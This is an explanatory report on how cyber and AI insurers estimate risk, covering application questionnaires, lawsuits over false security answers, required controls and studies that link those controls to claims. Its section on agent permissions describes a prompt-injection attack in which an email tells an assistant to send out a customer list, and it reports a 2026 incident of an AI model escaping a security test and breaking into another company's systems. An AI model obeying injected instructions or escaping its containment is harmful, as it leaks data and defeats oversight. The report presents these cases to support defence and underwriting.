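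A government database is still being proposed. In June 2025 the research organisation RAND argued for collecting incident data as part of federal support for catastrophic cyber losses, according to *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository* (Livesay, 2025).

### Test scores in place of claims

AI insurers have even less history, and what they have goes out of date faster. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. They estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a claim from three years ago involves a system that could only handle tasks about one five-hundredth as long. The usual approach, in which insurers start with small limits and expand as claims come in, would always lag behind. (Trout's co-authors include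 Romanosky and staff of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic.)

They propose using scores from performance tests as a substitute for claims data. The expected loss from an AI system can be written as

*number of tasks × failure rate × share of failures that lead to a claim × average cost of a claim.*

Suppose a shop's chatbot has 500,000 conversations a year. A tester runs 10,000 realistic conversations and finds 20 in which the chatbot promises a refund the shop does not owe. At that rate of 0.2%, the chatbot would make 1,000 false promises a year. If one in 50 leads to a claim and the average claim costs $800, the expected annual loss is $16,000, and an insurer with a target loss ratio of 50% would charge $32,000.

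Testing the shop's chatbot has advantages over what cyber insurers had. The tester can repeat the test whenever the shop changes the model, without waiting years for claims. The closest equivalent in cyber is a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a firm's network. It can show that a criminal could get in, but not how likely one is to try. The chatbot can fail without an attacker, because ordinary customers will ask it about refunds, so its failure rate in a realistic test is much closer to the loss frequency an actuary wants.

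Rare failures are harder to measure. If the chatbot gets through 3,000 test conversations without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 500 failures a year (a standard rule of thumb is three divided by the number of tests). Showing that it fails less than once a year would take about 1.5 million test conversations without a mistake, all of which would have to resemble what customers ask. Scores may also become less informative once money depends on them. Romanosky's presentation quotes Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. A developer who wants a cheaper policy could train the chatbot to do well on the test without making it more reliable elsewhere.

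In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail. This can uncover failures that realistic conversations would almost never trigger. But because testers pick the inputs most likely to cause failures, their success rate is a poor measure of how often a failure will happen in normal use.

Insurers can learn little about the size of a loss from either kind of test. In the shop example, the tests supply the 0.2% but not the one in 50 or the $800. They help most with estimating loss size when the system's permissions limit the damage. If an agent cannot issue refunds above $200 without a manager's approval, and red teamers fail to get around that limit, the insurer knows roughly the most that one bad refund can cost. Nothing similar limits what a court might award. Trout and colleagues point out that incidents have gone from invented refund policies in 2022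 to wrongful death suits in 2025. A chatbot that gives false answers about medicines could have the same 0.2% failure rate as the shop's and produce a single claim for $5 million.

### Usage as the measure of exposure

Cyber insurers used revenue or assets as a rough measure of how much a firm had at risk. For AI, an insurer could instead count what the system does. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to track each policyholder's usage. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so an insurer would need only a few such agreements.

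Usage can change a lot during a policy. According to the same report, companies' spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025 (growth of over 300%). If a customer's usage quadruples steadily over the year, its average usage is about 2.2 times the first day's, and a premium based on the first day's usage would be less than half of what it should be. Insurers could charge a deposit and settle the difference at the end of the year, as they do for workplace injury policies based on payroll. The bigger weakness of pricing by usage is that a thousand requests to move money carry much more risk than a thousand requests to tidy up emails, so an insurer would also need to know the agent's purpose and permissions.

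Counting usage also makes incident reports more useful. If reports of AI failures double while usage quadruples, each use has probably become safer. Trout and colleagues plot incidents against usage for this reason. But companies do not report every AI incident, just as they do not report every cyber incident, so the counts are incomplete.

They also want insurers to build a shared incident database modelled on CyberAcuView, and governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents. For less serious incidents, they propose a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. This data would probably be more useful for estimating the cost of claims than their frequency. Failure rates can change with every new model, and testers can measure them again each time. Court awards and the proportion of injured customers who sue should change more slowly, so a three-year-old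 case about a chatbot's bad advice could still help price a policy on its successor. But insurers will see those cases only if companies and other insurers share them, and cyber insurers had operated for more than twenty years before setting up CyberAcuView.

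## Security questionnaires and what they miss

To charge careful firms less, an insurer has to find out which firms are careful, and it mostly does so by asking them. A firm applying for cyber cover fills in an application form (a "proposal form" in Britain) about its business and security. Woods (2019), in *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer*, collected the forms of 11 insurers in the Lloyd's market and surveyed and interviewed their underwriters. Eight of the nine who answered the survey regularly used forms. Seven also telephoned the applicant's IT staff, and only one inspected the premises. Insurers rely on the form most for small firms, whose premiums don't pay for much further checking.

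### From the applicant to the underwriter

The applicant completes the form, often with a broker's help, and a senior manager signs it, possibly without understanding it. In *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers*, Bortnick and Meer warn that the average chief executive may lack the skills to follow the technical questions. They see the industry moving towards having the firm's technology and security chiefs answer them.

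Insurers usually begin by asking about the firm's size, sector and revenue, then what data it holds (payment cards, medical records) and on how many people. They also ask about past incidents, such as a network outage of more than 24 hours or the loss of an unencrypted device.

The security questions are mostly short and closed. Woods counted 1,043 questions in the London forms, of which 800 were closed. A 2020 form from the insurer CFC includes "Do you maintain daily offline back-ups of all critical data?" An Australian form from the same year includes "Do you protect all PII [personally identifiable information] and other sensitive data through Encryption?" Beazley asks on a 2023 form whether the firm encrypts data on laptops, portable media and backup tapes.

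Underwriters use the answers to compare applicants and to choose topics for a telephone call. This works less well for the largest buyers, who need several insurers to build a tower of cover. They usually present to all the underwriters at once and fill in only the lead insurer's form, or none, so the other insurers can't compare the answers with those they get on their own forms. One underwriter complained that brokers take "the path of least resistance", and another that insurers ask less when too many of them are chasing the same premiums.

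A poor answer may raise the premium only slightly. In one Californian price schedule, each of ten security questions moved the premium by around 5%, or $1,000 on a premium of $20,000. But the London underwriters said that many technical controls might affect whether an insurer made an offer at all, even if they did not necessarily change the price. A weak applicant therefore has a reason to overstate its security, because an honest answer may leave it without a policy and a false one has consequences only if an attack comes and the insurer checks.

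### What insurers ask about and what they leave out

*Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of these forms. The researchers matched each question on 24 British and American forms from 2008 to 2016 to two lists of recommended practice: the international standard ISO 27002 and the Critical Security Controls of the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. Questions on malware protection appeared in 23 forms, legal compliance in 22, backups in 19 and encryption in 18.

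The Center for Internet Security advises firms to start with the first five of its controls. Two of these are inventories of a firm's devices and software, and no form had a question about either. Another is control over administrators' accounts, which let their holders change almost anything on a network. Only one form mentioned administrators' privileges, and it did so in connection with social media.

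Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers care most about the controls that reduce the losses they pay for, which fits the emphasis on encryption and backups. California's notification law applied only to unencrypted data, so encryption could save an insurer the cost of 40,000 letters, and backups shorten the period of lost income it has to cover. An inventory helps a firm protect everything it owns, but its effect on any particular claim is harder to see.

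Rodney Adriko and Jason Nurse of the University of Kent repeated the exercise with a larger and newer sample in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (2024). They found 68 forms online, all dated 2016 to 2023: 29 from Britain, 26 from the US and 13 from Australia. The average form had 26 security questions, though a few had fewer than five and one had 168. They compared the forms with ISO 27001 (a sister standard of ISO 27002), the US government's Cybersecurity Framework, and Cyber Essentials, a short list of basic controls backed by the British government.

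| Topic | Forms with at least one question on it |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | 84% |
| Encryption | 81% |
| Malware protection | 79% |
| Software updates | 74% |
| Secure configuration | 69% |
| Control of users' access | 60% |
| Written security policies | 50% |
| Managing security incidents | 40% |
| Physical security | 15% |
| Recovery after an incident | 4% |
| Buying and developing software | 3% |

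The figure for recovery looks worse than it is. The US framework lists backups under protection, so a form with three questions about backups could still score zero for recovery. Many insurers also supply specialists after an attack, so they have less need to ask whether applicants have their own. The low figure for incident management is harder to justify, because a firm that reacts badly in the first hours can make a claim much larger before any specialist arrives.

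Both studies cover only forms that the researchers could find online, and underwriters may ask about the missing topics by telephone. The market also changed a lot after 2019, but 39 of the 68 forms in the Kent sample date from before 2020, and only a handful from 2022 or 2023. The sample is therefore better evidence of what insurers asked before ransomware losses jumped than of what they ask now. Still, Adriko and Nurse found more questions about access control and suppliers than the earlier study had, which suggests that insurers revise their forms, though slowly.

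### Why a true answer can mislead

Most questions are about whether a control exists, and few are about how well it works. One such control is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone, so a thief with only the password can't get in. Suppose a firm with 400 accounts introduced it for new accounts and then added it to the old ones, but forgot 12 that belonged to former contractors. When the insurer asks whether the firm uses multi-factor authentication for remote access, the office manager ticks "yes", which is true by any ordinary standard because 97% of the accounts have it.

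An attacker needs only one account. If a criminal buys the passwords to ten randomly chosen accounts at the firm, there is about a one in four chance that at least one account has no second check. The real chance is probably higher, because nobody has changed the contractors' passwords for years. An underwriter who reads the firm's honest "yes" as full protection underestimates the firm's risk.

Vague or rigid wording adds to the problem. Adriko and Nurse point to forms on which a firm must say whether it "regularly" installs updates, a word the forms don't define. On other forms, the firm must say whether it installs updates monthly. A firm that installs them every two weeks might feel bound to answer "no" and look worse than its rivals.

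An insurer could instead ask how many accounts lack multi-factor authentication, and who last checked. That would reveal the 12 old accounts if the firm looked for them. But longer forms put off customers and brokers, and hackers who stole detailed answers from an insurer could use them to attack its customers. On a 2017 British form, the insurer RSA asked for the make and model of the applicant's firewall and the version of its antivirus software. Hackers have since attacked several insurers, including CNA, Tokio Marine and AXA.

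### What happens when an answer is false

If a firm gives a false answer that mattered to the insurer's decision, the insurer can ask a court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as though it had never existed. US courts grant this in other lines of insurance. In 2024 a federal appeals court let an insurer rescind a waste company's general liability and vehicle policies because the company had misrepresented facts in its application, according to Plunkett Cooney's *Rescission Coverage Update* (2024).

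In the best-known cyber case, the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, on 6 July 2022. ICS had suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020, after hackers obtained an administrator's username and password. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that ICS told Travelers about the attack when it applied for cover and said it had improved its security. Its president signed the application and a separate statement on multi-factor authentication in March 2022. The $1 million policy began on 4 April, and in May a second gang got into one of ICS's servers.

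According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS had claimed to require multi-factor authentication for email, remote access and server access, among other things, but used it only on the firewall. Travelers said it would not have issued the policy if it had known. H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), a newsletter for hospital security staff, adds that the signed statements covered administrators' accounts, which insurers had almost entirely left off their forms before 2016.

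The dispute lasted less than two months. On 26 August the two sides jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from its inception, with no cover for any claim, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. Each side paid its own costs. The court entered the order on 30 August without examining whether ICS's answers were false or how complete multi-factor authentication must be before a firm can answer "yes". The case is also a poor guide to the firm with 12 forgotten accounts because, if Travelers was right, ICS had left almost everything unprotected, including the servers its answers specifically covered.

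An insurer can also write the answers into the policy as promises the firm must keep. Columbia Casualty, a CNA company, did this with Cottage Health, a southern California hospital group. The policy excluded any loss that arose from a failure to "continuously implement" the controls in the application. Rescission depends on whether the answers were true when the firm gave them, but an exclusion like this one can defeat a claim even if the answers became false only later.

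In late 2013, the records of about 32,500 Cottage patients were open to anyone on the internet. Columbia paid $4.125 million to settle the patients' lawsuit and more than $1 million for lawyers, notification and investigators, but reserved the right to ask for the money back. It sought repayment in May 2015. According to Business Insurance (2015), Columbia alleged that Cottage's servers allowed anonymous access and that Google's search engine had made the records public.

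Columbia Casualty Company's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) lists the disputed answers. Cottage had ticked "yes" to installing security updates within 30 days, replacing factory default settings, and auditing at least once a year every outside company that held its sensitive data. It had also said it required those companies to have enough money or insurance to pay for a breach. Columbia alleged that the answers were false and that the contractor involved had neither the money nor the insurance.

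The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed *Columbia Casualty Company v. Cottage Health System* (2015) on 17 July without ruling on these points, because the policy required the two sides to try mediation before going to court. Columbia was free to sue again and did so on 31 May 2016, this time also asking the court to rescind the policy. Neither the 2015 order nor the ICS order settled how far a firm's security can fall short of its answers before the firm loses its cover.

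According to CIO Dive, a partner at the accounting firm PwC said in 2026 that disputes over claims often centre on whether the policyholder was enforcing its security measures, especially multi-factor authentication, at the time of the breach. The threat of losing cover gives firms a reason to answer security questionnaires carefully. But if an insurer checks the answers only after an attack, it has already sold the policy at the wrong price to any firm that answered falsely, and it never learns about false answers from firms that weren't attacked.

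### What underwriters ask about AI

Insurers have begun to add AI to these conversations, though not in any standard way. Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, quotes Panos Leledakis, who founded a firm called the IFA Academy, on what his peers in commercial insurance are considering. They want to know whether a company has a policy on the use of AI, how it controls the data that AI tools can reach, and whether it trains its staff to recognise misuse. Leledakis has also started to see insurers look for:

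- a call back to a known number before anyone acts on a request for money, in case the voice or video is a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person)
- a human check on messages to clients that AI helped to write
- limits on putting sensitive data into public chatbots
- records and audits of what AI systems produce.

He could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive test, and he described the trend as "directional rather than formalized". This is one practitioner's impression, but it fits a 2026 warning from Rachel Turk, who oversees the market's performance at Lloyd's, that insurers had no baseline scenarios for assessing the risk from AI. Without those, an underwriter has little basis for deciding how much a bad answer should raise the premium.

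Several of these questions are about crime. The call back is a sensible defence against fraud, and a firm can say whether it requires one. But a firm has nothing useful to report about some other attacks. Daniel Woods, who led the 2017 study and now works for the insurer Coalition, told Andrews that a criminal needs only about ten seconds of footage of an executive to make a deepfake, and most companies can't keep their leaders off video.

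The questions about the company's own AI systems have the same weakness as the older security questions. A company can have a written policy, trained staff and full records and still run a chatbot that gives customers false information every day.

### Systems that change between renewals

A security questionnaire describes a firm on the day someone signs it. Ordinary computer systems also change during the year, as firms add servers and forget old accounts, but one small edit can change everything an AI system does. For example, the insurer covered the shop chatbot described earlier for $32,000 a year, assuming that few of its 1,000 false refund promises would lead to a claim. An edit to the chatbot could make that assumption wrong.

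Suppose that in March the company that supplies the underlying model replaces it with a new version. The failure rate might halve or double, and the shop may not notice. In May an employee adds a line to the prompt, the chatbot's standing instructions, telling it to keep unhappy customers from leaving, and it starts to promise more refunds. In July the shop lets the chatbot pay refunds without a manager's approval.

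The July change alone could make the insurer's estimate much too low. Even if the chatbot still makes only 1,000 false promises a year, it now pays out on all of them. At an average of $60 each, the yearly loss is $60,000, and if the policy covers it, the insurer pays out almost twice the premium. Yet the shop's January answers about AI policies, training and record-keeping are all still true.

Better questions would help with some of this. The insurer could ask whether the shop caps unapproved refunds, as in the earlier $200 example, and make it promise to keep the cap. A cap enforced by the payment system holds whatever happens to the model or the prompt. The insurer could also ask whether the shop repeats its tests after each change. A firm can keep these limits and procedures stable for a year even if the model changes.

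The insurer could also require the shop to report changes. Cottage had to tell Columbia about material changes only between signing the application and the start of the policy, though the exclusion applied for the whole year. Similar terms would be harsh on a firm that uses AI, because it could lose its cover if a supplier changed the model without telling it. But Columbia's policy had a useful exception that let health care firms replace a control with one "at least as effective". The shop could show that a new chatbot met this standard by running the same tests on it and the old one, if the policy specified the tests and the pass mark.

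A shop could practically notify its insurer of new permissions for its chatbot, which it might grant a few times a year. Reporting prompt changes would be much less practical, because staff may edit prompts every week. The shop could not report changes that the supplier does not disclose, so the insurer would need test results or usage data from the chatbot during the policy to price them.

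## Required security controls and continuous scanning

In older price schedules, a bad answer about security might add $1,000 to a $20,000 premium. After ransomware attacks began to surge in 2019, insurers started turning away applicants who gave such answers. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report from Marsh McLennan, which owns the broker Marsh, lists 12 security controls as a minimum requirement for cover and says that a firm lacking any of them was more likely to be refused.

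The threat of being refused coverage is a much stronger incentive than a surcharge, especially for a firm whose biggest customer requires it to have a policy. Insurers also use discounts. Trout and colleagues say that cyber insurers routinely take up to 25% off for excellent security, which would be up to $5,000 on the same $20,000 premium.

### What the usual controls stop

Most of the 12 controls make a ransomware attack harder. Suppose a gang wants to lock the furniture maker's order system. It might try to get in with an employee's password that it has bought. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) blocks this unless the gang also has the second proof of identity. Or the gang might use a known flaw in the firm's VPN, which staff use to connect from home. Patching (installing the manufacturer's security updates) closes the flaw.

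Once inside, the gang has to find the servers that matter, which can take hours or days. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each laptop and server that looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a program copying thousands of files at night. It can cut the affected machine off from the network. If the gang locks the files anyway, the firm can restore them from backups, as long as the gang couldn't reach the backups and somebody has tested that they work. An incident response plan sets out who may shut down the order system, whom to call first, and how to reach them if email is down.

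Backups don't help if a gang steals customer data and threatens to publish it. According to the *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* from Resilience, a US cyber insurer, the share of extortion claims in which attackers stole data without locking any files rose from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 65% in the second.

The list also includes hardening, which means turning off unneeded features and replacing weak default settings. Other items are email filtering, staff training, activity logs, limits on administrators' accounts, checks on suppliers, and replacing software that its maker no longer supports.

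### What an insurer can see from outside

An insurer can check some of this without asking the firm. A scanner sends connection requests to internet addresses that seem to belong to the firm and records the responses. Open ports, the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections, show which services an outsider can reach, such as remote desktop, which lets someone control an office computer from elsewhere and which ransomware gangs often exploit. The response often reveals the software's name and version, which the insurer can look up in public lists of known flaws. Insurers can also search collections of stolen passwords for the firm's email addresses.

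Insurers adopted external scans as ransomware spread, according to slides the insurer Coalition showed US state regulators at the NAIC (2024). A scan takes minutes, so it is cheap enough to use for small firms and to repeat during the policy.

Suppose a VPN manufacturer announces a serious flaw. The insurer searches its latest scans for policyholders with the affected device and emails each one's contact person, naming the device and the update it needs. The policyholder's IT contractor installs the update, and the next scan confirms it. But the contact may have left the firm, or the contractor may put off the update until the weekend. Pain and Romanosky report that policyholders also underuse the preventive services that come with their policies, partly because they worry that the information they share will affect their price or cover.

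Even a prompt alert can come too late. Resilience cites an industry estimate that attackers start using a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch exists. But the losses from software flaws among Resilience's customers in the first half of 2026 came from a missed patch on an internet-facing device, which a scan can find.

A scan reveals little about the inside of a network. It can't show whether 12 old accounts lack MFA, whether the backups work, or whether every laptop has EDR. Of the five controls in the furniture maker example, it can directly check only patching, and only on machines that face the internet. It also can't show whether an employee will believe a fake phone call. Resilience traced 85.3% of its losses in the first half of 2026 to social engineering, in which criminals trick people.

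Scan findings are still related to claims. Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* reports that Marsh McLennan compared its incident and claims records with data on 365,000 organisations from BitSight, a company that sells security ratings. Fourteen of BitSight's measures, including its overall rating, were correlated with incidents.

### Matching questionnaire answers to claims

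The studies below compare firms that have a control with firms that don't, so they can help show whether the control works, but not whether insurance led firms to adopt it. A firm might install MFA because its insurer demanded it, because a regulator did, or because a competitor had been hacked.

In its 2023 report, Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to a long security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted incidents that clients reported without an insured loss. For each question, it divided the likelihood of an incident among firms that answered "no" by the likelihood among firms that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 means firms without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

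| Control | Ratio | Share of firms with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security, a forerunner of current EDR | 2.23 | 82% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing tests for staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
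| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

The ratio for hardening is strikingly high, but a few incidents could change it substantially because only 4% of firms lacked hardening. If 1,000 firms had answered and 2% of those with hardening had an incident, four or five incidents among the 40 firms without it would produce a ratio of about 5.58, and two fewer would nearly halve that ratio.

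The patching figures are also odd, because the target of patching critical flaws quickly has a lower ratio than the target for high-severity flaws, which are less dangerous. A plausible explanation is that firms that aim to fix even the less urgent flaws within a week are well run in other ways, and the ratio partly reflects those other practices. Marsh McLennan tested each control on its own, so it could not separate a control's effect from that of everything else careful firms do.

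MFA did surprisingly badly. Firms that required it for administrators' accounts had slightly more incidents than firms that didn't (a ratio of 0.85), while firms that required it for remote access had somewhat fewer (1.25). Firms that used it for remote access, administrators' accounts and their most sensitive data together had the best result, with a ratio of 1.44, or about 31% fewer incidents.

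Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise two years later with answers from thousands of organisations. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that hardening was still among the four strongest controls, and that firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with EDR was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. If those drops compound, a firm with EDR on every machine would have about a third fewer breaches than a firm with none. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) explains that MFA had become so common that having it no longer did much to distinguish one firm from another, though firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker versions.

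### What a review of 18 studies found

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) is the broadest summary of this evidence. It covers 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academia, that link security controls to what happened to real organisations. The studies measured different things in different ways, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

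Reducing the attack surface (everything an outsider can reach and try to break into) came first, and fast patching came second. Coalition found that firms running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim, and that firms with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make one.

Part of a firm's attack surface comes from its size, so the firm can't do much about it. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in criminal abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security measures to the model explained only another 3%. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re likewise found that revenue predicted claims better than anything else it tested. Cyber insurers set the base rate by revenue, which looks sensible given these findings, even though a firm can't lower its revenue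 to get a cheaper policy.

The review also makes the weak result for MFA more puzzling. Microsoft found that MFA cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%, and Google found that prompts on a user's device stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms lose some of the benefit when they roll out MFA unevenly, or that Marsh's large clients face more capable attackers.

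Gaps in MFA's coverage can also explain much of the difference. Suppose half of a firm's incidents start in ways that MFA doesn't affect, such as a flaw in the VPN, and a third of the rest start with accounts that the firm forgot to enrol. Even if MFA stops 99% of the remaining attacks, the firm's incidents fall by only about 33% in total, close to what Marsh McLennan found.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether the firm has it, and that requiring specific controls is therefore unlikely to reduce risk much. This is a serious objection to a list of minimum controls that a firm can satisfy by ticking "yes", but a weaker one to a requirement that specifies coverage, such as MFA on every account that can log in remotely.

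None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, so their results may partly reflect other differences between careful and careless firms. One study found that firms with MFA paid 69% of ransoms, compared with 81% for firms without it, but a second login step doesn't help a firm recover its files. Woods and Seymour think MFA was probably a sign of better security in general. Researchers also study what they can measure, so there is much more evidence about internet-facing servers than about internal controls.

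Most of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Industry reports often leave out details of their methods, and a vendor is unlikely to publish a finding that its own product doesn't work. Woods and Seymour work for Coalition, one of the insurers whose research they review. They are somewhat reassured that the top two controls are tedious maintenance jobs that are hard to sell as products. That makes the ranking more believable, but insurers that sell scans also benefit from evidence that scannable weaknesses matter.

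### What the 2026 claims reports add

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) uses claims from 2021 to early 2026, mostly from firms with less than $500 million in revenue. It traces 87% of 2025 ransomware claims to remote access services and none to email. More than 40% of those ransomware claims involved one gang, Akira, and 86% of its victims had a device from SonicWall, which supplies VPN equipment.

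About 60% of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product. To judge whether the product helped, we need to know how many similar firms had one. If 80% did, firms without it were hit about 2.7 times as often as firms with it, and the product would have helped a great deal.

At-Bay also reports that the only victims to escape full encryption had specialists watching their EDR alerts around the clock. This makes sense, since two-thirds of the attacks came at night or at weekends. In one case, an intruder with stolen VPN credentials started probing 126 machines at 2:10 in the morning, and At-Bay's team shut the intruder out within 15 minutes. But At-Bay sells this monitoring, and firms that pay for it may be better protected in other ways. At-Bay adds that none of its monitoring customers made an Akira claim in 2025, but this means little if it had few such customers. If one firm in 300 would normally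 make such a claim, a group of 300 customers would have a 37% chance of making none by luck.

Resilience's midyear report covers larger firms, with average revenue of about $2 billion, and uses claims from January 2024 to June 2026. It emphasizes social engineering, while At-Bay's report emphasizes remote access, but some of the difference may come from how the two companies sort claims. If an employee installs a fake software update that steals a VPN password, and a gang uses the password to log in, At-Bay's categories would put the attack under remote access and Resilience's would put it under social engineering. An insurer could reasonably respond with stricter VPN rules or better staff training, depending on which report it reads.

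Resilience also examined manufacturers' claims from March 2021 to February 2026 and attributed about 26% of losses to misconfigured MFA. Risk & Insurance's *MFA Misconfiguration Is the Costliest Point of Failure in Manufacturing Cyber Claims* (2026) notes that these losses exceeded those at firms with no MFA.

Badly configured MFA may still be better than none. If 20 manufacturers in 100 have set it up badly and only five lack it, the 20 can easily lose more in total even if each of the five is at greater risk. A few large claims can also dominate such figures. Ransomware accounted for only about 12% of the manufacturers' claims but 90% of their losses, and Resilience says that misconfigured MFA enabled the most expensive attack. Across all its customers in the first half of 2026, Resilience attributed only 5.4% of losses to governance failures, a wider group that includes misconfigured authentication.

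The manufacturing figure still fits the earlier point that a truthful "yes" about MFA can mislead an insurer. A Resilience adviser says every client knows MFA is required, but few can say confidently what percentage of their privileged accounts have it.

### Certification and repeated testing for AI

The closest thing AI has to a list of minimum controls is certification, in which an outside auditor checks a company against a published standard. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks and show how each treats hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make with apparent confidence:

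- ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023, doesn't mention them. It tells organisations to define how they verify their systems.
- The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends safeguards against them but is voluntary and offers no certificate.
- STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, has a general control for checking outputs.
- AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company released in 2025, prescribes specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against source material, and requires the system to pass tests run by a third party.

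AIUC-1 is also the only one of the four that sets a pass mark for performance. It requires quarterly tests and is revised quarterly by its publisher. Trout and two co-authors disclose that they work for the publisher, and they acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more burdensome and changes more often than the others.

Insurers have used certification before. In 1894, US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and its mark became, in practice, a condition for insurance. But unlike a toaster, an AI system can change after it is certified. Standards can also take years to develop. In 1995, the laboratory began investigating a type of circuit breaker that prevents electrical fires, and the US electrical code required it in 1999. If an AI standard took four years, few firms would still be using the systems it covered.

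Trout and colleagues propose measures beyond AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests, which already exist. They want insurers to reward certified firms, and reinsurers to encourage this and possibly make certification a condition of cover. They also suggest auditing in two rounds, with time in between for the firm to fix problems. A firm that doesn't fix them would face a higher premium or be refused renewal. For systems with several agents, they recommend "chaos testing", in which testers deliberately corrupt one agent's output to see whether the others catch the error or spread it.

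### Limits on what an agent may do

Permissions are the AI safeguard that most resembles a traditional security control. Suppose the furniture maker has an AI assistant that reads incoming email, searches the firm's files and sends replies. A criminal emails the assistant an instruction to find the customer list and send it to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model may follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

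Under the "rule of two", an agent may do at most two of three things: handle untrusted input, see private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes. The firm could let the assistant read email and search files but have an employee send the replies. The criminal's instruction might still fool the assistant, but the customer list would not leave the firm unless the employee sent it. Trout and colleagues call the rule a best practice and suggest that underwriters check whether an applicant's staff can explain it.

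A limit like this has an advantage over a filter for malicious messages, because a criminal may find wording that the filter misses. But the limit makes the assistant less useful, and it doesn't prevent mistakes that happen without an attack, such as the shop's chatbot promising refunds it shouldn't have.

A capable agent may also get around its permission limits. Resilience describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a security test, gained internet access and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. An insurer that gives credit for a permission limit therefore needs to know what enforces it and whether anyone has tested it against a similarly capable model.

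### Monitoring through model providers

A scan from outside would reveal even less about AI than about ordinary computer systems. An insurer can talk to a firm's public chatbot, but it can't see an agent that works on the firm's internal accounts. The company that supplies the model can see much more. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers get data from model and cloud providers on which version of a model a policyholder uses, whether it has turned off the provider's content filters, how often the provider blocks its requests, and which tools its agents use.

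This could catch changes that a yearly questionnaire misses. In the earlier example, the shop's model changed in March, and in July its chatbot started paying refunds without approval. The provider's records could show the new version and, if the refund tool ran through its service, a jump in payments. They could also show that a chatbot insured for customer service had started giving financial advice.

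This is still a plan, modelled on agreements that cyber insurers already have with cloud companies. Policyholders would have to let a supplier share information about their business, and the plan would miss firms that run open models on their own machines. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to rely on frequent audits first, partly to find out which controls reduce losses.

No AI safeguard yet has the kind of evidence that exists for MFA. Developers can measure how often a filter stops an attack in a test, a measure roughly comparable to Microsoft's 99% figure for individual accounts. But insurers lack a study like Marsh McLennan's, which compares claims from firms with and without a safeguard. Such a study of attacks on AI systems may be some time away, because Resilience recorded no losses from prompt injection, model exploitation or misuse of agents in the first half of 2026. Insurers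 could prepare by recording what share of a firm's agents each safeguard covers, since they learned so little from a simple "yes" about MFA.

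## Whether insured firms became more secure

Many insured firms have installed multi-factor authentication, tested their backups and improved their patching, but some would have done so anyway. To credit insurance with the improvement, we have to know whether the same firm would have been less secure without it. Nobody can observe this directly, because a firm either has a policy in a given year or doesn't. Researchers therefore have to compare insured firms with other firms, and uninsured firms, the obvious choice, are a poor comparison.

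### Why comparing insured and uninsured firms misleads

Suppose half of 2,000 firms hold a lot of valuable data and have a 4% chance of a serious attack each year, while the other half have a 1% chance. Suppose also that insurance cuts any firm's risk by a quarter. The high-risk firms worry more, so 800 of them buy a policy, compared with 200 of the low-risk firms.

| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
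| High-risk firms | 800 firms, 24 attacks | 200 firms, 8 attacks |
| Low-risk firms | 200 firms, 1.5 attacks | 800 firms, 8 attacks |
| Total | 1,000 firms, 25.5 attacks | 1,000 firms, 16 attacks |

Without insurance, the 1,000 insured firms would have suffered 34 attacks. Because they suffer about 60% more attacks than the uninsured firms, a researcher might wrongly conclude that insurance made them careless.

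The error can also make insurance look more effective than it is. Suppose insurance does nothing to prevent attacks, but insurers turn away most of the high-risk firms and cover only 200 of them, along with 800 low-risk firms. The insured firms then suffer 16 attacks and the uninsured ones 34, so insurance seems to halve the risk.

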